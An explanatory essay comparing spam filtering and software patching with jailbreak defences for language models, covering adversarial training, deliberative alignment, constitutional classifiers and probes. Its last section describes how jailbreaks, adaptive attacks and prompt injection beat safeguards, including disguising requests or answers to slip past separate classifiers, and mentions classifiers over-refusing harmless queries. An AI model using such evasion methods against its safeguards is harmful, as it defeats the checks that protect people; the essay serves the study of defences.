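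Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues complained in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the only remedy for such tricks was "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". They tried to automate this work by treating filtering as a game. The spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains something if it gets through, so the spammer picks the set of changes that loses the least while still fooling the filter. The filter can calculate those changes, so when a message looks innocent, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. Messages that only just look innocent become suspect, because the spammer stops making changes as soon as the message can get through.

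They tested this on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams, and it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to twenty words. The filter that anticipated the added words missed 93 and had no false positives. This is an impressive recovery, but the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the simulated spammer assumed that the filter would not anticipate the change.

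When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. The filter began to treat the spammer's favourite words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter stopped treating them that way, the spammer used them again. In this simple setting, the filter's results alternated between two levels and did not get steadily worse, even though both sides kept adapting.

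A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much work the attack takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give every word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible, and it missed 31 per cent fewer spams. Lowd and Meek then counted the words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

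| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, without access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sending test messages until enough good words turn up | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Sending test messages to find the best words | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

Spammers had to make good guesses about which words to add. Words that were frequent in news reports and rare in spam worked well, and anyone could find them by comparing two public collections of text. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using so many of them. A spammer who added the most common English words usually needed a thousand or more. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) correctly cited the results for random and common words as evidence that neither kind works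 against naive Bayes.

The more accurate filter was also easier to beat once a spammer could test it. It relied on a few words with very large weights, and nine of those words were enough to beat it. A developer who compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

### What retraining recovered

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. They padded the spam in one half of their test mail, added it to the training data with extra weight, retrained both filters and tested them on the other half. Before retraining, the two attacks that used test messages had cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to 99.9 per cent. After retraining, in three of the four cases, the filters blocked slightly more padded spam than they had originally blocked unpadded spam. In the fourth, they blocked 0.15 per cent less.

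The filter recovered completely, but only from an attack it had already seen, because the padding in the second half of the mail came from the same word lists as in the first. Lowd and Meek did not let the spammer search for new words against the retrained filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the recovery would transfer to new lists. They wrote that "we assume (and hope!)" filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

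A spammer can also attack the retraining. A team including the computer scientist Blaine Nelson showed this with SpamBayes, an open-source filter based on Graham's approach. The attacker sends messages filled with ordinary dictionary words, expecting the recipient to label them as spam. The filter then learns that ordinary words are signs of spam and starts blocking real mail. Controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter unusable. One of the team's two defences greatly reduced the damage. The team also noted that SpamAssassin used a learned filter as only one of several components, which limits the harm a poisoned filter can do.

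Retraining is also expensive because it requires collecting and labelling new examples, as *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) points out. The paper proposes a group of filters that detects when its performance may be slipping and retrains without human help. In tests on spam blogs, this greatly reduced the number of retrainings. Large mail providers have less need of such a method because millions of their users label spam for free whenever they report it.

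### Checking the sender

Mail providers also began to judge messages by where they came from. Blocklists record the network addresses of computers that have sent spam, and a mail server can refuse connections from those addresses without reading the messages. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of other people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely.

For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a large botnet called Storm, which let them observe blocklisting from inside. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. Blocklisting reduced deliveries at most of the domains Storm targeted, though many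 smaller ones seemed to have no effective defence.

Email allows anyone to put any address in the "From" line, so a spammer could exploit the good name of a bank or a friend. Three standards now address this. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes. A spammer can pass both checks using an unrelated domain, because neither check requires a match with the address the reader sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires mail to pass at least one of the checks using a domain that matches the visible one. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

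Google and Yahoo made these standards close to compulsory for bulk senders in February 2024. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts now has to use all three, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 per cent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer mail services in 2025.

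Authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, but a spammer can register a domain and set up all three standards correctly. Authentication helps against spam when providers combine it with the domain's reputation. They can limit how much mail they accept from a new domain, which has no history, and a domain that sends spam soon gets a bad reputation that the spammer can't repair by rewording the message.

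### Twenty-eight sales

Graham had argued in 2002 that filters would win by making spam unprofitable, since fewer spammers would bother if fewer people saw and answered their messages. Nobody outside the trade knew how many sales spam produced until Kanich and colleagues used the Storm botnet to find out. They altered the instructions passing through part of the botnet so that links in its spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copies recorded visits and took no payment details.

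In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these altered messages for an online pharmacy. Only 28 visitors reached the purchase page. The researchers counted each of these visits as a sale, which works out to about one for every 12.5 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. With so few sales, chance alone could have shifted the total by a third either way, and the researchers warned against applying their rate to other campaigns.

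Filters were part of the reason for the low rate. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, fewer than 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

The pharmacy campaign earned about $7.80 per million messages, and the spammer would probably have received roughly half of that. Hiring someone to deliver a million messages cost a little under $80. The campaign would have lost a lot of money at that price, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running it themselves and paying only to maintain their botnet. The researchers estimated that the whole network brought in around $7,000 a day for the pharmacy.

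Graham was right that filters would put pressure on spammers, but many of them responded by sending more. If sending costs almost nothing, a spammer whose messages get through half as often can make up the loss by sending twice as many. Spam volume can therefore rise because filters have improved, so it is an unreliable measure of how well they work, just as the number of signatures was for antivirus software.

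### Three banks

Spammers also have to get paid. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the business from the link in the email to the customer's parcel. The researchers collected nearly a billion spam links over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than a hundred orders for pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. For 76 of the purchases, they learned which bank had received the money. Only 13 banks were involved, and the researchers estimated that three of them handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

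Most other parts of the business were easy to replace. A domain name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a merchant who lost a bank needed days or weeks to arrange another, and few banks knowingly accepted this kind of trade. Investigators could identify a bank with a few test purchases, faster than spammers could replace it. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to these banks.

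Something close to this soon happened. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that Visa had tightened its rules in mid-2011 and classified online medicine sales as high-risk. In November 2011 Microsoft began complaining about merchants selling pirated copies of its software. Within the month, one sales programme told its partners that the bank had frozen its accounts. Stefan Savage (2013), a member of both research teams, later reported that 90 per cent of the programmes selling pirated software had shut down. Efforts against the larger pharmacy trade were less concentrated and had a smaller, though still significant, effect.

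The sellers adapted to this too. Some pirated-software programmes survived by dropping the brand whose owner was complaining. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that filtered incoming orders for investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

### What was replaced and what was maintained

Learning from labelled mail replaced hand-written rules as the main way to recognise spam by its text, although SpamAssassin and others kept their rules alongside it. Sender checks and pressure on banks were bigger changes, because they work whatever the message says. Retraining a filter, adding an address to a blocklist and reporting another merchant all maintain existing methods.

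Much of this maintenance only catches up with tricks that spammers have already used. Retraining against padded spam might well count as degenerating by the standard taken from Lakatos, since Lowd and Meek showed recovery only from word lists the filter had seen. Yet spam filtering has succeeded for two decades while depending on such retraining. Each retraining uses labels that people supply while clearing their inboxes, adjusts the weights of thousands of words at once, and protects everyone who uses the filter. The spammer then has to find new words and needs millions of deliveries to make a sale, and some recipients will report the message long before that.

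When Google announced its rules for bulk senders in October 2023, it said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. The percentage is Google's own figure, and it can't include spam that neither Google nor its users recognised. If the figure is right, up to about 15 million unwanted messages still get through each day. Spread over more than a billion users, that is a tolerable nuisance, because most of these messages take up only a second or two of the recipient's time.

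The same arithmetic is much less favourable when one message can do serious damage. Kaspersky counted more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15 per cent more than in 2024. A criminal who writes one false invoice for one accounts department doesn't need millions of deliveries, and nobody else receives a copy they could report first.

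## Patching software flaws: when fixing one at a time works

Once engineers fix a flaw in a program, it is gone from every updated copy, whereas filtering spam never ends because spammers can always write another message. If the program has a limited number of flaws and the repairs add no new ones, each fix leaves attackers fewer to find. This is the best reason to keep fixing flaws one at a time, but security researchers have disagreed for two decades about how much fixing flaws reduces the number left to find.

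### Sparse or dense

A vulnerability is a programming mistake that lets an attacker into a system. In 2014 Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it found, so that software companies could fix them, or keep them secret as weapons. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, defenders can hope to find most of them, and each fix takes a weapon away from everyone. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find does little to hinder anyone using those the Chinese find.

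In his conference speech *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2014) made the same point with numbers. Removing one of six flaws is an improvement of about 17 per cent (Geer said 15), but removing one of six thousand makes no detectable difference. He bet that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. He admitted that if they were common, his plan would only raise costs for software companies and taxpayers.

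Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use. Nobody reported it for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. If people tend to find the same flaws, fixing them hinders attackers even when thousands of obscure flaws remain.

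Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposes that flaws are sparse within a closely studied program such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but that the world's code is vast and changes fast. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that all modern software in use still has undiscovered flaws. Both could be right, but neither settles whether patching is worthwhile, because the number of flaws left matters less than how often anyone runs into them.

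### How fast failures should fall

Suppose people run into flaw i on average rᵢ times per hour of use, and engineers fix it completely the first time anyone does. The chance that the flaw is still there after t hours is exp(−rᵢt), and while it remains it causes rᵢ failures per hour. Adding up all the flaws gives the expected failure rate after t hours:

R(t) = r₁ exp(−r₁t) + r₂ exp(−r₂t) + …

Patching works very well for a program with 100 equally common flaws, each of which shows up on average once per 100 hours. At the start, the program fails 100 × 0.01 = 1 time per hour. If each flaw is fixed when it first shows up, it has a probability of exp(−10) of remaining after 1,000 hours of testing. The failure rate is then about 0.000045 per hour, or one failure in two and a half years of continuous use. Every further 69 hours of testing halves the rate.

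In most large programs, some flaws show up daily and others once in a decade. Suppose rare flaws are more numerous, so that the number with rates between r and r + dr is (c/r) dr. Every tenfold range of rates then contains the same number of flaws, about 2.3 if c = 1. There are 2.3 flaws that show up between once an hour and once in ten hours, another 2.3 between once in ten hours and once in a hundred, and so on. The sum becomes an integral over all rates:

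R(t) = ∫ r × (c/r) × exp(−rt) dr = c ∫ exp(−rt) dr = c/t

With c = 1, a program tested for 1,000 hours still fails 0.001 times per hour, or about once every 1,000 hours on average. Halving that rate takes another 1,000 hours of testing, as much as the program has already had. A real program has a rarest flaw, so the rate eventually falls faster than this, but few developers can test for long enough to see it.

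Finally, suppose programmers add one new flaw per hour to the program with 100 equal flaws. Engineers also fix one per hour on average, so the total stays around 100. The failure rate always settles at the rate new flaws arrive, whether the program contains 100 flaws that each show up once in 100 hours or 10,000 that each show up once in 10,000 hours. Engineers therefore can't tell from a steady stream of failure reports how many flaws are left.

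| Hours of testing | 100 equal flaws | Many rare flaws (c = 1) | New flaws replace fixed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 failures per hour | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Early results can be misleading. After 100 hours, the program with equal flaws fails 37 times as often as the one with many rare flaws, but after 1,000 hours it fails less than a twentieth as often.

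Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) gave the general explanation of the c/t curve in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They were trying to explain a puzzle from IBM, where a researcher named Adams had reviewed the history of bugs in the company's mainframe operating systems. The chance that any one bug survives testing should fall exponentially, but the failure rate of the whole system fell only as c/t, a constant divided by the testing time. Brady and colleagues showed that the exponentials add up to this slower curve under quite general assumptions. They acknowledged that Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in December 1996.

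The formula also puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For any r, r exp(−rt) is at most 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so a program that starts with N flaws and gains no more has a failure rate of at most N/(et) after t hours, however the rates vary among the flaws. With 100 flaws and 1,000 hours, that limit is 0.037 per hour. Some depletion is guaranteed if the number of flaws is finite, the fixes add no new ones and people keep using the program in the same way.

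The last condition is the hardest to meet. Testing removes only the flaws that the tests trigger, which is why the paper's title refers to Murphy's law. Brady and colleagues observed that a new tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that a debugging team has already tested. An attacker acts as a new tester and deliberately tries what the others left out. An attacker may find in an afternoon a flaw that ordinary users would meet once in a century, which is one reason it is uncertain whether fixing jailbreaks reduces the supply at all.

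### Looking for depletion in real programs

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper, the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked for depletion in public records and found little sign of it. He used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to count the flaws reported in four operating systems in each quarter after release. The totals were 111 for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 51 for Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 for FreeBSD 4.0. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the quarterly counts, and none showed a statistically significant decline.

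He also grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software. Among the 1997 to 2000 groups, discoveries clearly declined only for 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws and ignored several biases that make flaws seem to run out faster than they do, he got a half-life of about two and a half years, meaning people would find half of the remaining flaws in that time.

Rescorla concluded that looking for flaws and publishing them might not be worth the effort. Publishing a flaw does harm at first because it tells attackers about the flaw before many users have installed the fix. It does more good than harm only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw, which is unlikely when there are very many flaws. He made an exception for research into new kinds of flaw and into ways of finding flaws automatically.

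Rescorla's data are weak evidence against depletion, as he partly recognised. For Red Hat Linux, his best-fitting line shows quarterly reports falling by about 0.6 each quarter, which is steep for a system that averaged around five. But the margin of error was too wide to rule out a flat line. With so few flaws per system, he could easily have missed a substantial decline.

ICAT also didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, worked out these dates from the source code. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, because if flaws weren't running out there, they probably weren't running out anywhere. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code for the release in which each first appeared. Of the 140, 87 were already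 present in the earliest release they studied. Nobody could add to these older flaws, so flaws in new code couldn't hide a decline in them.

Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain. The expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. But the decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the older flaws.

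Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models on these reports, and only a logarithmic one fitted acceptably. Its failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so OpenBSD behaved more like the program with many rare flaws than the one with equal flaws. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the older flaws. I would treat that percentage with caution, because the model in its usual form has no fixed total, and the number of flaws found keeps growing ever more slowly. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), an earlier analysis, was more hopeful, but Ozment later added a note to it saying that, on the larger data set, depletion starts later and runs more slowly than he had predicted.

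Flaws in new code offset much of the gain from patching. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, fixes to the older flaws fell from 55 in the first seven releases to 32 in the next eight. Over the same two periods, fixes to flaws introduced with newer code rose from 18 to 35. The total fell only from 73 to 67, which understates the effect of patching, because the old code was getting safer.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They found that both programs became more secure over time, but today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. So the improvement seems to come largely from removing old mistakes.

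None of these researchers could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports about old code may fall because fewer flaws remain or because hackers have lost interest in it. Reports can also rise while a project is improving. After Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project became much more active. By the end of 2016 its developers had fixed 91 vulnerabilities and made the code considerably simpler, but a chart of known flaws would have made the project look like it was getting worse.

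### Fixes that create faults

About 7 per cent of security fixes in open-source projects fail to remove the flaw completely, and nearly 5 per cent harm the software in some way. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for either problem.

Frederick Brooks, who had led development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a much higher estimate for faults in general. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that fixing one has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. If that chance is q, and engineers have to fix the new faults too, removing one original fault takes 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) fixes on average. That is 1.25 fixes when q is 20 per cent and two when it is 50 per cent, but the work never ends if q reaches 100 per cent.

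Imperfect fixes also slow the removal of flaws. Brady and colleagues mention a model in which each fix removes, on balance, only 0.85 of a flaw. In the program with 100 equal flaws, the failure rate after 1,000 hours would then be about 0.0002 per hour, more than four times the rate with perfect fixes.

IBM researchers László Belady and Meir Lehman studied how this problem changes as a system grows. They followed OS/360 through more than twenty releases and published their findings in *A Model of Large Program Development* (1976). Brooks, reporting their early results, wrote that the number of modules, the separate parts of the system, grew steadily with each release, while the number of modules each release affected grew exponentially. A quick repair often makes one part of a program depend on details of another, so the next repair has to change both. Belady and Lehman concluded that a system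 people keep changing becomes more disordered unless someone works specifically to prevent it. Their evidence came mainly from one very large system, but it suggests that q can rise over the years and that a team can lower it again by tidying the code.

Machine-learning systems can develop a similar problem without anyone editing old code. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) describe "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose a company's model scores comments for abusiveness and rates those on a medical forum 0.3 points too high because they mention body parts. Retraining the model is slow, so an engineer trains a small second model that takes the first one's score and learns to subtract 0.3 for medical comments. Another engineer then builds a third model on top of the second to handle a forum for teenage patients.

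Each correction works on the day it goes live. A year later, the original team improves its model to score medical comments properly. The second model still subtracts 0.3, so these comments now score too low, and the third model receives scores unlike any it learned from. Improving one part has made the whole system worse, so the team may decide that it is safer to leave the flawed model alone. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest teaching the original model to distinguish the cases itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the new task.

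They drew on engineering experience and did not measure how often such deadlocks occur. But the same problem can arise wherever one learned part has adapted to another's mistakes. A safety classifier tuned to one chatbot's habits could go wrong in this way when the developer improves the chatbot.

### Android's change of language

Another way to reduce flaws is to stop making a particular kind. In the programming languages C and C++, a programmer who sets aside space for 100 characters has to make sure that nothing writes a 101st. If the programmer forgets, an attacker may be able to take control of the program by sending a longer input that overwrites neighbouring memory. This is a memory-safety vulnerability. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these mistakes, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it tries to write outside its space.

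Google (2024) described how engineers across the industry had patched flaws after someone reported them, added protections that made flaws harder to exploit, and used fuzzing, or bombarding a program with unusual inputs to make it crash. All of these helped, but they cost money every year, and memory-safety flaws continued to make up around 70 per cent of vulnerabilities across the industry. In about 2019, Google's Android team began to move new development to memory-safe languages.

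| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 | over half | – |
| 2021 | over half | – |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2023 | between 24% and 35% | slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected in September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | – |

The counts for 2019 and 2022 come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), and the latest share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The counts matter because the share of memory-safety flaws can fall just because other flaws become more common. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, Android had roughly 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and 158 in 2022, and that increase accounts for part of the fall in the share. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, by 62 per cent over those years.

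The new languages may not have caused all of this. In a 2022 post quoted in LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, Google cautioned that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ code safer. Still, the languages rule out the mistakes directly, so it would be surprising if they had played only a small part.

Google left most of the old code in place because older code has fewer flaws left. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years and disappear exponentially, the fraction left at age a is exp(−a/λ). With λ = 2.5 years, five-year-old code has exp(−2), or about one seventh, of the flaw density of new code. Google used longer lifetimes from an outside study of open-source software and calculated that five-year-old code has a flaw density 3.4 times lower than new code. Rewriting everything would have put the most effort into the code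 with the fewest flaws left, and new code can bring new mistakes of other kinds. Google instead focused on making the old and new languages work together.

Google simulated a code base that doubles every six years, with flaws that last 2.5 years on average and a ten-year switch to safe languages for new code. The number of memory-safety flaws dropped sharply even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because that code was getting older on average.

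The exponential formula probably underestimates somewhat how many flaws remain in old code. Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD data, and if rare flaws are numerous, more of them survive than the formula predicts. People also tend to examine recent changes more closely, which makes old code look cleaner than it is. This weakens the case for never touching old code that handles something especially sensitive, but it doesn't undermine the decision to deal with new code first.

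Rust has been much safer than the languages it replaced. Vander Stoep reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and the Rust code is young, but even five more undiscovered flaws would raise the density to only about 1.2 per million lines. The C and C++ figure is about 150 times the density of reported flaws in OpenBSD, so the two projects must be counting very different things. Rust code also needed less upkeep, as engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

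The one Rust flaw was in code that read image files. It was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Such sections make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that crash a program when it writes past the end of a block. Google had kept this older protection when it adopted Rust.

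Google also continues to patch Android. TechRadar's *Google patches 129 Android security flaws* (2026) reported that the March 2026 update fixed a memory flaw in a graphics component from the chipmaker Qualcomm, which attackers already seemed to be exploiting. The flaw affected 235 chipset models. Writing new Android code in Rust doesn't fix a chipmaker's existing components or prevent a programmer from forgetting to check a password, so engineers still have to find and fix those flaws one at a time.

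## Jailbreak defences since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within days users were sharing prompts that got it to answer requests it should have refused. Developers have been repairing safeguards ever since. As with spam, attackers can always write another message, but developers' repair methods have changed. They first trained models on refusal examples for each published trick, then trained them against generated attacks and taught them to reason about safety policy. The best-defended systems now combine this training with separate classifiers and account checks.

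### Refusals for each published trick

At first, developers mostly responded to a popular jailbreak by training the model to refuse it, which usually stopped the published version. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can still usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

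In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two reasons why safety training kept failing. The first is that a model has competing objectives. Its training rewards it for following instructions and continuing a text naturally, as well as for refusing harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these goals against each other. The second is that a model learns many languages, formats and styles in its main training phase, but its safety training covers only some of them. It may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse. A bigger model still has competing objectives, and its wider abilities can include more forms that safety training doesn't cover.

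Patching a model to refuse one wording leaves both causes in place. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do badly, because companies patch those. But the mechanism behind a jailbreak carries over, and an attacker can build it into a new prompt. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. A developer who patched a thousand combinations a day would need over 270 years to get through them.

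One patch can stop many similar combinations. But if companies mainly block the exact prompts in circulation, and the same mechanisms keep working in new prompts, the patches are mostly ad hoc and the method seems to be degenerating.

### Training against generated attacks

Developers can also generate attacks in bulk and train the model to withstand them, which researchers call adversarial training. In its full form, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

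min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

Here x is a harmful request, a is an attack from some set A, and L is a penalty that is high when the model complies. The inner part finds the attack that works best against the current model, and the outer part adjusts the weights to resist it. The best attack then changes, so the search has to start again after each adjustment. This takes a lot of computation, and many developers of defences have instead trained models on attacks they gathered beforehand.

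That shortcut had already failed for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the search ran inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack in A. They suspected that language model researchers were repeating the mistake, so they attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

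The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time against three defences that had trained models on known attacks. Two others, which add clarifying text to the prompt, had let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard list of attacks but let through more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. Of four detectors that screen text separately, the most resistant let through 71 per cent. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively beat every defence on a selection of the scenarios. An automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the same selection.

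These results show that tests using fixed lists of attacks badly overstated how well the defences worked. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. Only two of the twelve defences were mainly designed to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email. Nasr and colleagues also set no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take. One well-known automated attack makes about 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a single short string of text, and a company has a reasonable chance of noticing a customer who does that.

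### Teaching models to reason about the rules

In December 2024 OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment. A model first reasons about many requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. The developer then removes the policy and trains the model on the reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them before it answers. This addresses narrow coverage more directly than training on more examples of refusals, because a model that reasons about a request's purpose may recognise a harmful request in a form that its safety training never included.

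Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings. Reasoning also produces text that a separate monitor can read. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that testers can usually jailbreak a model but find it very hard to stop it from spelling out the harmful plan in its reasoning. If he could have only one layer of defence, he would make the model reason and then monitor the transcript.

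A model's general ability does much less to protect it from jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

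### Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic put much of its effort into classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permitted explaining school chemistry and forbade explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every topic. The researchers had these translated and paraphrased, and had some disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as it appeared, so that the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

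With this method, the developer patches the system against a new danger by editing a rule and generating thousands of new examples, which can include kinds of request that nobody has reported.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype defence, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for a company to use it.

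The researchers then trained a more practical version of the classifiers and ran an automated test on jailbreak attempts they had kept out of training. The model refused over 95 per cent of these attempts with the classifiers and 14 per cent without them. This directly tests whether the defence transfers to attacks it was not trained on, though only those on a fixed list. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real queries and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty for the system had produced one universal jailbreak.

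Anthropic's researchers also looked for weaknesses themselves. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified two groups of successful attacks. Some hid the request from the classifier that checked requests, and others disguised the answer from the classifier that checked answers. Both worked because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. The researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, instead of training the old classifiers on examples of each disguise.

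The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pick out the exchanges that needed a closer look. Later they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a very simple detector that uses the main model's own activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In an example that the researchers worked out, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, a short piece of text, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not make a harmless answer look dangerous. In the final system, the probe watches everything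 and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

The researchers counted an attack as a serious break if it made the model answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaks per million test queries | Real queries refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
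|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper. But their own version of the old pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so the redesign itself reduced refusals by about a third.

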